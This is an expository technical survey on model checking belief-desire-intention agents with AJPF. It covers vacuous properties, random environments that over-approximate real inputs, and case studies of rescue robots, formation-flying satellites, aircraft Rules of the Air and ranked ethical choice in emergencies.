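The problem is older than the verification of agents. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the term "antecedent failure" to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant, and reports that most early work on detection used a definition by Beer and co-authors. In the usual example, which *LASA* (2025) repeats for chip verification, the specification requires a grant after every request, but the system never sends a request, so the specification holds trivially.

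Kupferman and Vardi (2003) observe in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that model checkers can return a counterexample if a property fails, but most return no evidence if it holds, so the user has no run to inspect.

Vacuity detection looks for a part of the formula that could be replaced with any other formula without changing the answer. In □(B obstacle ⇒ ◊A stop), replacing ◊A stop with "false" gives □¬B obstacle. The robot without sensors satisfies this too, so it satisfies the original formula whether or not it stops. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe a vacuous property as one that could be made stronger and still hold. They add that such properties often point to a fault in the model, its environment or the property itself.

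Beer and co-authors gave an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended the approach to richer languages and used a stronger definition, under which every part of the formula has to affect the answer. In the simplest cases, this takes roughly one more model-checking run for each part, which adds a lot of time with a tool as slow as AJPF.

The extra work is not always worthwhile. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point out in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity need computationally demanding algorithms, and that users do not regard every vacuity found in practice as a problem.

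The standard test does not flag □¬B obstacle when the formula holds only because the robot has no sensors. Replacing B obstacle with "true" gives □¬true, which fails immediately, so by this test B obstacle affects the answer and the robot's success looks genuine. Replacing only the word "obstacle" inside the operator would reveal the problem if the belief base were empty, because any other word would give the same answer. But if the robot believes anything at all, for instance that its battery is full, then □¬B battery_full fails and the word "obstacle" appears to matter. A developer therefore has to check deliberately for belief formulas that hold trivially in this way.

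### Companion properties

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a test for antecedent failure. For each condition p in a requirement, the developer writes a formula stating that p never happens, □¬p in the simplest case. If that formula holds, the requirement is vacuous.

For the stopping rule, this test produces the formula □¬B obstacle, which looked like a safety guarantee. If it holds, the robot never believes there is an obstacle, so the stopping rule never comes into play and the proof that the robot stops for obstacles is worthless. In an environment that can report obstacles, the formula should fail, and the counterexample is a run on which the robot learns about one.

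This suggests that □¬B bad is a poor general replacement for □¬bad. It makes sense if "bad" is something only the agent's own choices can cause. If the environment can cause it, a well-informed agent will sometimes believe that it has happened, and the requirement should instead restrict what the agent does. Fisher, Dennis and Webster took a similar approach with their satellite. They could not prove that it always believes it is on its path, because that would need an impossibly strong assumption about the environment, so they checked that it intends to return after noticing that it has left.

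The following checks are for a robot that should drive only when the way is clear. They cover the gaps described so far, and three of them should fail.

| Check | Expected result | What the opposite result means |
|---|---|---|
| □¬P obstacle | Fails | The verification environment never reports an obstacle |
| □¬B obstacle | Fails | The agent never believes there is an obstacle |
| □¬A drive | Fails | The agent never drives, so rules about driving are vacuous |
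| □(A drive ⇒ (B clear ∧ ¬B obstacle)) | Holds | The agent may be driving without information or despite a warning |

If □¬P obstacle fails but □¬B obstacle holds, the environment provides information about obstacles but the agent's program loses it, so the developer knows to look for the fault in the program. All of these are ordinary properties that AJPF can check without modification.

AJPF tests a property on all runs, so ◊B obstacle holds only if, on every run, the robot at some point believes there is an obstacle. The developer only wants to know that such a run exists, so they check □¬B obstacle and expect it to fail. The counterexample is a run in which the robot forms the belief.

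The last check in the table may fail for a harmless reason. `A drive` remains true until another action changes the environment, so an obstacle reported just after a move can produce a violation. The counterexample shows whether the report came before or after the robot drove.

These checks establish that the belief can arise and that the program then acts in accordance with it, but they don't show that the robot detects every obstacle.

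### The earlier definitions for AgentSpeak

Before AJPF, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translated programs in a restricted version of AgentSpeak into Java or the input language of the model checker SPIN (*Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*). Their property language has operators for belief (Bel), desire (Des), intention (Int) and action (Does). It also allows only atomic statements inside Bel, Des and Int.

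Under their definition, an agent believes a statement if the statement is in its belief base. They also assume a closed world, so the agent counts as believing that a statement is false whenever the statement is absent. This removes the distinction between B¬bad and ¬B bad. The robot without sensors would count as believing that there is no obstacle, so even proving □B¬bad would not show that the robot is safe. The toolkit behind AJPF does distinguish between not believing something and believing that it is false. Anyone comparing results from the two systems needs to know which convention each uses, because a sentence such as "the agent believes there is no obstacle" can describe an agent that simply has no information about obstacles if the system assumes a closed world.

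AgentSpeak and AJPF are closer in how they treat goals. An AgentSpeak agent intends a goal if it has adopted a plan for it, even if that plan is on hold. It desires everything it intends, plus any goals still waiting for a plan. Similarly, in AJPF, whatever satisfies I also satisfies G.

In the older language, Does refers to the next action that the environment will carry out, whereas A in AJPF refers to the last action that changed the environment. A rule linking an action to a belief therefore applies to the agent's beliefs just before the action in the older language, and to its beliefs afterwards in AJPF. The older operator is arguably the better fit for a rule such as "drive only if you believe the way is clear".

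The translation to SPIN was also much faster than the Java version. Bordini and colleagues tested their approach on a robot that collects garbage and takes it to a second robot to burn. For one property, SPIN took about 66 seconds, while the Java version took almost 19 hours. Dennis and colleagues checked the same property in AJPF, which took 9 hours. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) still describes AJPF as slow.

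The garbage robots also show what can happen when a formula combines beliefs with facts. In this language, a statement without an operator refers to the simulated environment. One of the six specifications was

□((Bel r1 garbage(r1)) ⇒ ◊garbage(r2)),

which requires that whenever the collecting robot, r1, believes there is garbage at its location, there will eventually be garbage at the location of the burning robot, r2. The authors thought it was valid, but it turned out to be false. After r1 has dropped a piece of garbage next to r2, r2 may burn it before r1 updates its beliefs. For a moment, r1 still believes there is garbage where it is standing. If that was the last piece on the grid, there will never be garbage at r2's location again. The other five specifications held.

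## Replacing the environment with every possible percept

The garbage robots moved around a simulated world with its own rules, such as what happens to garbage when a robot burns it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* describes a way to check agents that doesn't require such rules. The developers list the percepts and messages that could reach the agent, and the model checker tries them in every combination and order. If the agent's choices are acceptable in all of these runs, nobody needs to predict which run will occur in the real world.

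### Building the stand-in

The list comes from the agent's interface, which is everything that can enter the program from outside. The search robot's interface has a single percept, which reports a human in its square. The satellite's interface has more, but its architecture makes them easy to find. Sensor data reaches the satellite's agent only through the abstraction engine, whose code has one symbol for giving the agent a belief and another for taking it away. Dennis and colleagues searched the code for these symbols and listed what they found. To list the messages, they looked for "send" instructions in the other agents' programs. They did this by hand, and would like to automate it so that developers do not overlook an input.

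A Java environment then supplies the inputs at random. If n percepts can each be present or absent independently, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. The cruise control in Dennis's *Verifying autonomous systems* has four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Each time the car acts, the verification environment gives the agent one of the 16 possible subsets, regardless of what the car has just done or which percepts the agent last received. Dennis calls this an "unstructured abstraction" of the world.

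In an ordinary test, the random number generator would pick one subset. Java Pathfinder instead follows all of them, so 16 subsets produce 16 branches. Probability doesn't affect the branching, so a sensor report that occurs once in a million hours gets its own branch, just like the most common one.

The environment also needs a rule about when inputs can change. The search robot gets a new random input whenever its program asks for percepts, which is once per reasoning cycle. For the satellite, Dennis and colleagues limited the model checker's search by assuming that actions take time but reasoning does not. The satellite's inputs therefore change only when the agent acts, which includes asking another component for a calculation.

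The checker runs an automaton for the negated property in step with the program. In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues describe how the agent's interpreter notifies the checker whenever it reaches a state that might be relevant. For the search robot's requirement about leaving, the automaton needs only two states, "watching" and "violated". It moves to "violated" if the robot believes it can leave without believing either that it has found the human or that the area is empty.

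The checker explores pairs of a program state and an automaton state, and reports a counterexample if it reaches a pair that contains "violated". The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same construction as the basis of tools such as SPIN and NuSMV. AJPF builds the pairs as it goes along, which makes verification more efficient, according to *Model Checking AORTA*. The state counts reported by Dennis and colleagues refer to these pairs.

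### What success and failure mean

An input sequence records which percepts and messages reach a program, and at what points in its execution. Let E be the set of sequences the stand-in can produce, and R the set the real sensors and other agents can produce. If every sequence in R is also in E, the stand-in is an over-approximation of the real environment. A checker that has found no violation in E has then found none in R either. The developers do not need to know exactly what R contains, as long as it lies inside E.

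The search robot's verification environment needs no model of a human or rubble, only reports. On some runs, the sensor reports a human and withdraws the report in the next cycle. A simulation with a perfect sensor and at most one motionless human would produce ten kinds of run on a 3 × 3 grid, one for each square the human could occupy and one for an empty grid. The random environment is crude, but it can support a strong result because it covers those ten as well as false alarms, missed detections and a survivor who crawls away.

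The proof covers only real inputs that are on the list and arrive at moments that the stand-in allows. It does not cover a percept that the developers forgot, or one that reaches the satellite's agent halfway through its reasoning, because both lie outside E.

The argument also depends on AJPF's formulas having to hold on all runs, because removing runs cannot make such a formula false. A claim that some run exists may become false when runs are removed. For example, if a developer checks □¬B obstacle hoping that it will fail, the counterexample shows that the program can form the belief if it receives the percept, but the real camera may never deliver that percept.

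A failure is harder to interpret because it may be spurious, meaning that the failing run uses inputs the real world never produces. For example, the random environment sometimes sends the cruise control percepts that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues say it is debatable whether this is impossible in the real environment, since a broken sensor could send contradictory reports. If one extra plan is enough to handle the case, it makes sense to add it without settling whether the case can occur.

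Requirements that something eventually happens often fail spuriously. The rubble-lifting robot keeps working until its sensors report that the area is clear. In the random environment, there is a run on which they never do, so the checker refutes the claim that the robot will eventually believe the human is free, and no sensible change to the robot's program would fix that.

If the developers decide that the program is right, they can restrict the environment so that it no longer supplies the inputs that led to the violation. Alternatively, they can add an assumption to the property, making it "if the rubble is eventually reported clear, then …". The checker still explores the run that violated the original property, but that run breaks the assumption, so it no longer counts as a violation. The satellite study uses both methods.

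### Two properties of the search robot

The requirement about leaving, □(B leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)), holds in the random environment. Only two of the robot's plans add the belief "leave", so a careful reader of the program would expect this result. The check adds assurance that no timing of sensor reports can violate the requirement.

The requirement still permits some odd behaviour. Suppose the sensor first reports a human after the robot has started marking the last square as empty. The interpreter does not retest the plan's guard, so the robot finishes marking the square, derives that the area is empty, and leaves while its sensor is reporting a human. The property holds on this run because the robot believes the area is empty.

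Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has been in every square:

□¬B human ⇒ (◊B at(0,0) ∧ ◊B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◊B at(2,2)).

This check took 14 seconds and needed 13 states, compared with 52 states for the requirement about leaving. This is probably because a run can violate the property only if the sensor never reports anyone, so the checker can drop a run as soon as the sensor reports someone.

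When the authors write the formula out for all nine squares, they put everything inside the □, as □(¬B human ⇒ …). That version would fail if the robot found a human in the second square, because the robot did not believe it saw anyone at the start and never visited the other seven squares. The English description and the authors' shorter formula both match the version above, which is presumably the one they checked.

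The robot records its new position before its wheels turn, so the property could hold even if the robot never moved. Dennis and colleagues later add assumptions about sensors and motors to prove that the robot actually finds a motionless human.

### Satellites in formation

The search robot was an example written to illustrate the method. The satellite software came from a separate project on agent-based control, and its programmers had not planned to verify it.

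The satellites fly in low Earth orbit, between about 250 and 2,000 km up, and circle the Earth in roughly 90 minutes. Each one is within range of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so a satellite that develops a fault often has to deal with it without help from the ground. In the study, each satellite had to take up a position in a formation and cope with a broken fuel line on the way.

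The software has four components. The physical engine flies the satellite using feedback control. The continuous engine performs calculations, such as finding a route to a position. The reasoning engine is the BDI agent, written in a variant of Gwendolen, and the abstraction engine connects it to the other two. When the agent requests a route to the middle of a line, the abstraction engine turns the request into a call to the continuous engine. When the result arrives, the abstraction engine gives the agent the belief that a route exists. It also monitors fuel pressure, and if the pressure in a thruster's output line drops below 1, it adds the belief that the thruster is broken. Each of the three thrusters has two fuel lines, so the agent can repair a first failure by switching lines.

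The researchers had already tested the system in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware faults, and on physical satellites in a test facility, where they pushed them off course. They then model checked only the reasoning engine, leaving out the other three components.

Dennis and colleagues used the abstraction engine's code to identify four kinds of belief that could reach the agent: the satellite is close to a given position, a given thruster is broken, a thruster is using a given fuel line, and a route to a given position is available. They could not list the route names in advance because the continuous engine generates them while it runs. But the agent only passes each name on without examining it, so a single made-up name could stand for all of them.

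Twenty-five separate statements covered the eight possible positions, three thrusters and two fuel lines per thruster. If each statement could be present or absent independently, the checker would have to test more than 33 million subsets every time the agent acted. The researchers therefore allowed only a few inputs in each check and published the list of those inputs next to the result.

In the simplest check, the agent had to reach the middle of a line. The environment could tell it that it was close to the middle and that a route was available, or withhold either report. It sent no messages and never reported a broken thruster. Two assumptions went into the formula, given here with simplified names:

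- planning succeeds: □(A request_route ⇒ ◊B have_route)
- execution succeeds: □(A fly_route ⇒ ◊B in_position)

Under these assumptions, the agent eventually believes that it is maintaining its position in the middle. The assumptions are about beliefs, so they do not require the satellite to be where the agent thinks it is. The check shows that the agent's program links the steps of requesting a route, flying it, noticing that it has arrived and starting to hold its position, whatever order the reports come in. Without the assumption about planning, the researchers could still prove that the agent either ends up maintaining its position or never believes it has a route.

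Next, the researchers allowed the environment to report that any of the three thrusters was broken. The conclusion was then only that the agent comes to believe either that it is maintaining its position or that a thruster is broken. To recover the stronger conclusion, they assumed that switching fuel lines works and that a broken thruster never leads the agent to abort. These assumptions made the automaton bigger, and with all three thrusters it became too big to build in a reasonable time, so they settled for a check in which only one thruster could break. Writing assumptions into the formula makes them easy to read, but in the worst case the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

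The assumption about aborting is also questionable. The agent itself decides whether to abort, so the assumption restricts the program as well as the world. If a programming error made the agent abort after a repairable fault, that run would break the assumption and so could not count as a violation of the property. An assumption about the reports alone would have been safer, for example that a thruster never fails while using its second fuel line.

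The last group of checks involved a leader agent that assigns positions to four satellites. The leader has no sensors, so its environment consists of random messages from the satellites. The researchers assumed that every satellite eventually responds, and left out thruster failures to save time. They note that their results do not cover corrupted messages or unknown and malicious agents.

| Agent | Result | States | Time |
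|---|---|---|---|
| Single satellite | Comes to believe it is maintaining its position, if planning and execution succeed | 33 | 12 s |
| Single satellite | Comes to believe this or that a thruster is broken, under the same assumptions | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Single satellite | Comes to believe it is maintaining its position despite faults in one thruster, if repairs work | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
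| Follower | Comes to believe it has told the leader that it is in position | 602 | 5 min 33 s |
| Leader | Comes to believe the line is complete, if all satellites respond | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader | Never believes it has put two satellites in the same position | 2,751 | 26 min 47 s |
| Leader | Always moves on from a square to a line, if all satellites respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

These figures come from the 2014 journal article. The preprint gives 10 seconds for the simplest check and different counts for several others, although both versions give the figure of 16,609 states.

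In the English description of one requirement, the leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. The printed formula is weaker. It requires only that if the satellite is on the left, it is not both in the middle and on the right, so a leader that put the same satellite on the left and in the middle would pass. Replacing "and" with "or" would make the formula match the English description.

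The most useful result of the study was a set of extra plans. Model checking exposed situations that the program did not handle properly, in which information changed very quickly. In one, the agent had already aborted when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster, which then reported that it was broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases and note that neither simulation nor testing had found the errors. This is plausible because a tester using the gremlin has to think of inserting a second fault at exactly the wrong moment, whereas the random environment covers every moment. The study checked only one program, and the people who checked it had also developed the method, but they still found mistakes in working, tested software.

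### How the number of cases grows

Each additional yes-or-no percept doubles the number of subsets the checker must try at every action. The simplest satellite check had two optional inputs, and so four subsets. The check with three breakable thrusters had eight optional inputs, and so up to 256 subsets. From the first check to the second, the number of states rose about 500-fold and the time about 400-fold.

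The number of states does not always grow as fast as the number of percept subsets. In the 2014 study, Dennis and colleagues checked a cruise control that stays in one lane, with four percepts, and another that changes lanes, with seven. The number of subsets rose from 16 to 128, but the number of states rose only from 7,127 to 8,366. Many of the extra branches probably led to states that the checker had already seen. The checker can stop exploring a branch at such a state, but it first has to run the program to reach it, and the checking time more than tripled, from about 7 minutes to 23. The comparison is rough because the two programs and their properties also differ.

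Checking agents separately can reduce the number of states and the time needed. When the search robot and the lifting robot ran together, the checker needed 254 states and 78 seconds to show that, assuming messages arrive, the lifter eventually believes the human is free once the searcher believes it has found one. The researchers obtained the same result by checking each robot alone, with random messages in place of its partner, and combining the two proofs using ordinary logic. The separate checks needed 52 and 28 states and took 25 seconds in total.

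Narrowing the environment helps too. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Dennis assumes that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions leave 10 of the 16 subsets. Checking one property of the cruise control took 4,906 states and just over 32 minutes in the random environment, compared with 1,677 states and about 8 minutes in the narrower one.

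The proof now depends on the driver behaving as assumed. Dennis demonstrated this by removing the code that overrides a driver who accelerates when it is unsafe. The altered program violated the property in the random environment but satisfied it in the narrower one, where that situation never arose. The tools had generated the narrower environment from a formal description of the assumptions, and could generate a runtime monitor from the same description. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will, the monitor detected the broken assumption and issued a warning. A developer who narrows the environment by hand gets the same gain in speed but not the monitor.

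### Later tools

The satellite timings are now dated. The researchers ran their checks on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory and described their tool's slowness as their most urgent problem. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF runs offline, so a slow check does not slow the running agent. However, it does limit how many percepts developers can include and how often they can repeat a check after changing the program.

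One remedy is to export a model from AJPF to a faster checker. AJPF explores the whole program again for every property, whereas an exported model can be reused for many. Developers can export to SPIN or to PRISM, which also calculates probabilities. *Model Checking of vGOAL* summarises a comparison of the three tools in which PRISM was clearly the most efficient, but the largest example had only 408 states. That is too small to show whether exporting would make a problem like the one with three breakable thrusters feasible to check. Generating the model still requires running the agent's program through AJPF, so the slowest part may remain.

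Developers can avoid that step by translating the agent's program directly. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) does this for agents written in the language sEnglish. The translator creates a PRISM variable for each belief and another for each plan to record its progress. PRISM then imitates the reasoning cycle in two steps, updating the beliefs and then the plans. The translation takes tens of milliseconds, not counting the checking. But anyone relying on the result has to trust the translator.

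*Model Checking of vGOAL* addresses this worry by proving that its translation preserves the meaning of the agent's specification. Yang and Holvoet tested it on a warehouse system in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states, and the whole process took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries per robot, it had 45,743 states and took more than seven hours on a 2020 laptop. NuSMV spent only 24 minutes of that time checking the model, and generating the model took the rest, which suggests a faster checker alone would not have helped much.

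For large cases, Yang and Holvoet offer a shortcut. They check each robot alone, and then all three robots together with one delivery each, in every combination. For the seven-hour example, this meant eleven small checks, which took 25 minutes in total. An error in any of them shows that the full system is faulty. The full system can still be faulty if they all pass, so the shortcut is good for finding mistakes early but does not replace the full check.

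The largest vGOAL model has nearly three times as many states as the largest satellite check, but the two are hard to compare. The warehouse robots can't be sure that their own actions, such as docking, will succeed, and the model lists the possible outcomes of each action. This environment is much narrower than one that supplies arbitrary percepts. Yang and Holvoet had not yet compared their tool directly with AJPF on Gwendolen programs, but they planned to.

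Researchers have also modelled systems without a BDI agent by letting an unpredictable component do anything. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes models in which a language model replaces the random environment and may return any of its possible answers. The checker then examines the software around the language model.

Recent work with AJPF has kept the agent small. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a robot for inspecting nuclear sites and left its navigation to conventional, formally unverified software. A separate Gwendolen agent's only job is to stop the robot if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A Java component reads the distances from a laser scanner and sends the agent a "too close" percept if the smallest distance falls below a threshold. With a single yes-or-no percept, the checker has only two inputs to try at each step, so the growth seen in the satellite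 study hardly occurs.

Benjumea and colleagues verified the agent in AJPF, used Dafny to verify its integration with the rest of the robot, and tested the result in simulation and in the laboratory. They do not claim to have verified the sensor processing or the safety of the whole robot. Their design allows a thorough check of the decision that matters most in an emergency, but not of all the robot's decisions, including where it should go and how.

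## Checking intentions and actions against beliefs

Stopping a robot takes a single command, but success in most tasks also depends on the world. For example, a robot can lift rubble for hours without freeing anyone. For such tasks, *Verifying autonomous systems* proposes proving that the agent always tries to do what it should. AJPF has operators for intentions (goals for which the agent has selected a plan) and for actions, but none for trying, so developers have to express "tries" in terms of intentions and actions.

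### From believed consequences to intentions

The article states a general principle:

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Fisher, Dennis and Webster derive the property that an agent does not intend φ if it believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad. They derive it from the requirement that the agent should believe nothing bad will happen, but the derivation needs another premise. If an agent believes that nothing bad will ever happen and that achieving φ leads to something bad, then by ordinary logic it should believe that it will not achieve φ. To conclude that it does not intend φ, we must also assume that agents never intend what they believe they will not achieve. An interpreter that selects plans by testing their guards does not enforce this assumption, so developers have to check it for each program.

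The implication that expresses "leads to" has to cover all future moments, which means putting a □ inside B. In ordinary logic, "if φ then ψ" is true whenever φ is false. A robot that adopts the goal of crossing a room normally believes it has not crossed yet. If the implication concerned only the present moment, the robot would trivially believe that having crossed leads to something bad, and the principle would forbid the goal. Even with the □, the principle forbids an agent that believes a crash is inevitable from intending anything it could achieve before the crash, because the crash would still follow.

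AJPF cannot check the principle because it allows only atomic statements inside B and I. Fisher and Dennis give an example of a harder requirement: if I believe with more than 75% probability that the shop assistant will eventually have the goal of selling me shoes, then I intend to leave within five seconds. They say full verification systems for such combinations do not exist yet, but many useful requirements don't need them.

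Developers can approximate the principle by giving each dangerous consequence a name. For a robot that might cross a damaged floor, they could introduce the belief "cross_unsafe" and check

□(B cross_unsafe ⇒ ¬I cross).

Each goal needs its own property of this kind. The program now has to predict the consequences, because some belief rule or sensor component must determine when to add "cross_unsafe". If nothing ever adds it, the property holds vacuously. The cruise-control requirement follows the same pattern but constrains an action instead of an intention, since the car may change lanes only if it believes the lane is safe.

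The approximation also creates a timing problem. Suppose the robot is already crossing when a sensor reports a crack. The interpreter carries on with the intention, so the robot may believe the crossing is unsafe while still intending it, and the check fails. Programmers have to write plans for dropping goals. The lane-changing car in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, for example, has a plan that drops the goal of overtaking once the car is no longer in its overtaking mode. If such a plan takes a few cycles to run, relaxing the property to B cross_unsafe ⇒ ◊¬I cross to allow for the delay would be too lenient, because a robot that finishes the crossing also stops intending it.

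### The lifting robot

When the rubble-lifting robot learns where a human is, it adopts the goal of freeing them. It has four plans for this goal. It drives to the square, lifts rubble as long as it does not believe the area is clear, lifts the human once it does, and finally records that the human is free. Since its sensors may never report a clear area, the developers proved a property about its intention instead of its success, given here with simplified names and an outer □ so that it covers the whole run:

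□(B human ⇒ ◊(I free ∨ B free)).

Whenever the robot believes there is a human at some position, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are free. The second option covers a robot that has already finished. The paper's English description mentions only the intention.

This check can find combinations of beliefs for which the guards allow no plan. The printed program seems to have such a gap, because the plan for driving to the square requires that the robot does not believe the area is clear, and the plan for lifting the human requires that the robot is already there. A robot that believed the area was clear before it arrived would have the goal but no applicable plan, so it would form no intention. Since the property held, the verification environment presumably never reported the area clear before the robot arrived and then kept reporting it.

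With an extra assumption, the developers could also prove something about the result. If, whenever the robot intends to free the human, it eventually believes the rubble is clear, then receiving the searcher's message eventually leads it to believe the human is free:

□(I free ⇒ ◊B clear) ⇒ □(B received ⇒ ◊B free).

The assumption is convenient but too strong. If the programmer forgot to put the lifting command in the second plan, the robot would still intend to free the human. The assumption would therefore still guarantee that the rubble clears, and the proof would succeed even though the robot never lifts any. Tying the assumption to the action, as □(A lift_rubble ⇒ ◊B clear), would expose the mistake, because it would guarantee that the rubble clears only if the robot lifts some.

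### The satellite that leaves its path

For the satellite, *Verifying autonomous systems* splits the claim that it will notice and try to correct an error into two parts. The first is that if the satellite leaves its path, it will eventually recognise this. That depends on its sensors and needs separate evidence. The second is that once it believes it is off its path, it will intend to return:

□(B off_path ⇒ ◊I on_path).

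Here "B off_path" stands for the article's B¬on_path.

In English, the satellite intends to return "as soon as possible", but ◊ sets no deadline. Some delay is legitimate, because fuel venting from a broken line can push the satellite off its path, and it then has to switch valves before it calculates a new route. The formula does not distinguish this delay from one in which the satellite puts off the decision for a year.

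The developers also tried to prove a stronger property, that under suitable conditions the satellite always eventually returns to its path. The attempt failed and revealed several bugs. In one, the satellite received a message during the repair with instructions to go somewhere else, and its goals and plans interacted so that it tried to move to two places at once. Checking the intention property might well not have revealed this bug, because the satellite still intended to reach the right place while also trying to reach the other.

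If thrusters can fail beyond repair, even that stronger property is out of reach. The developers could still prove that eventually the satellite either always believes it is on its path or has informed ground control of a problem:

◊(□B on_path ∨ B informed_ground).

For an operator, this may be more useful than a promise to keep trying, because the ground team can act on the report.

### Three Rules of the Air

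Webster and co-authors applied the method to an unmanned aircraft. They selected a few of the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow, which they treated as a written description of good human behaviour. According to Fisher and Dennis, the basic agent has 36 plans. It taxis, holds, lines up, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. Its simulated environment has a sensor unit that reports other aircraft, a navigation manager that reports on the flight path, and an air traffic controller.

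*Verifying autonomous systems* gives three of the rules with the formulas that the researchers checked in AJPF:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| If two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each alters course to the right | □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)) |
| Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)) |
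| An aircraft does not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) |

The first rule requires the pilot to act, but the formula requires only a belief about the aircraft's direction. The formula would hold for a program that wrote "direction(right)" into its belief base and never sent a command to the autopilot. It also has no ◊, so the agent must have this belief in the same state in which it believes an object is approaching. Since a real aircraft needs time to turn, this suggests that the belief records the direction the agent has chosen, not a measured heading.

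Fisher and Dennis list "turning right" as an example of the agent's beliefs, and turning right to avoid an approaching object as an example of its intentions. The researchers could therefore have ended the formula differently, and each ending would have given a different result:

| Conclusion of the formula | What a proof would show |
|---|---|
| B direction(right) | The agent believes its direction is to the right |
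| ◊I turn_right | The agent eventually selects a plan for turning right |
| ◊A turn_right | The agent eventually gives the command to turn right |

The third version is closest to what the regulation requires of a pilot. None of the versions shows that the aircraft turns, because turning also depends on the autopilot and the control surfaces.

The name "objectIsApproaching" stands for much of the rule's meaning. The regulation applies to aircraft that approach head-on with a danger of collision, and the sensor unit has to detect when both conditions are met. The taxiing formula has a similar weakness. If the program failed to delete "taxiClearanceGiven" after take-off, the aircraft could land, taxi again without permission and still satisfy the formula, because the old belief would remain.

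The first two rules can conflict when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome, because one calls for a right turn and the other for a left turn. If all the conditions in both formulas were true at once, the agent would have to both believe and not believe that its direction was to the right, so no program could pass. The English version of the second formula avoids this by defining "changeHeading" as turning as part of navigation. An agent that turns to avoid a collision does not have this belief, so the second rule does not apply. The developers' definition therefore gives collision avoidance priority, which is sensible, but a regulator would have to read the definition to find that out. According to the paper, verification can also highlight inconsistencies between the rules, which could be as useful to a regulator as the proofs.

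### Choosing the least bad option

A pilot will break the Rules of the Air to save a life. Fisher and Dennis describe an aircraft that is bound to crash but can still choose between a school, a field full of animals and a road. The principle that an agent never intends what it believes leads to something bad does not help the agent choose, because every option leads to something bad.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues replace the prohibition with a ranking. They extend Gwendolen into a language called Ethan, in which the agent also stores a list of ethical concerns. Each concern has a context (such as a phase of flight), an outcome to avoid, and a rank that is higher for worse outcomes.

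The agent does not use the ranking in a normal flight. The study assumes that the programmer's plans are ethical and already verified against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the agent has tried a plan without success, it asks a separate planner for alternatives. The planner returns several plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate, and the agent uses the ranking to choose the least bad one. If that plan fails, the agent moves on to the next, because it does not try the same plan twice for the same goal. The agent does not share the ranking with the planner because the agent's owner may not want to reveal it. In the study, the planners were simple stand-ins with fixed answers for each scenario.

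The researchers developed three scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the right-hand side. The planner offers three routes:

| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
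| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

To compare two plans, the agent sets aside the concerns that both violate and prefers the plan whose most serious remaining violation is of a less serious concern. If those concerns are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations. It therefore turns left, even though going straight on would violate only one concern. The comparison ignores how likely or how severe a violation is, so a slight risk of hitting a person counts the same as a near certainty. *Verifying autonomous systems* had already named probability as the most important next step. The aim was to verify that an agent never chooses an action that it believes is more likely than its other options to lead to something bad.

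In another scenario, an aircraft approaches head-on. In the ranking, breaking the turn-right rule is less serious than a collision, so the agent may turn left if turning right would make it hit something. Turning left would violate the formula for the first Rule of the Air, and the violation would be intended. Developers who add ethical reasoning to an agent therefore also have to revise the legal properties.

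The main requirement compares the chosen plan with the alternatives. As Fisher and Dennis put it, if the chosen plan violates some concern, then every other available plan violates one that is at least as serious. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describes three ways in which the researchers explored the agent's choices:

- They used plans without any particular content and tried every combination of violated concerns, checking that the agent always chose the least unethical plan.
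- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, checking that the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in.
- They fixed the plans and consequences but varied whether the plans succeeded, checking again that the agent always chose the least unethical one.

The first approach is the most general, but the number of cases grows quickly. With four concerns, each plan can violate any of 16 combinations of them, so three plans give 4,096 cases. Fisher and Dennis say that checks in AJPF take minutes or hours.

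The requirement as stated in words is weaker than the ranking. Suppose one plan damages airport hardware and another damages both the same hardware and the aircraft. The first plan ranks higher, but an agent that chose the second would still meet the requirement, because the first also damages the hardware, which is the more serious concern. To detect this error, the developers would have to check the full comparison.

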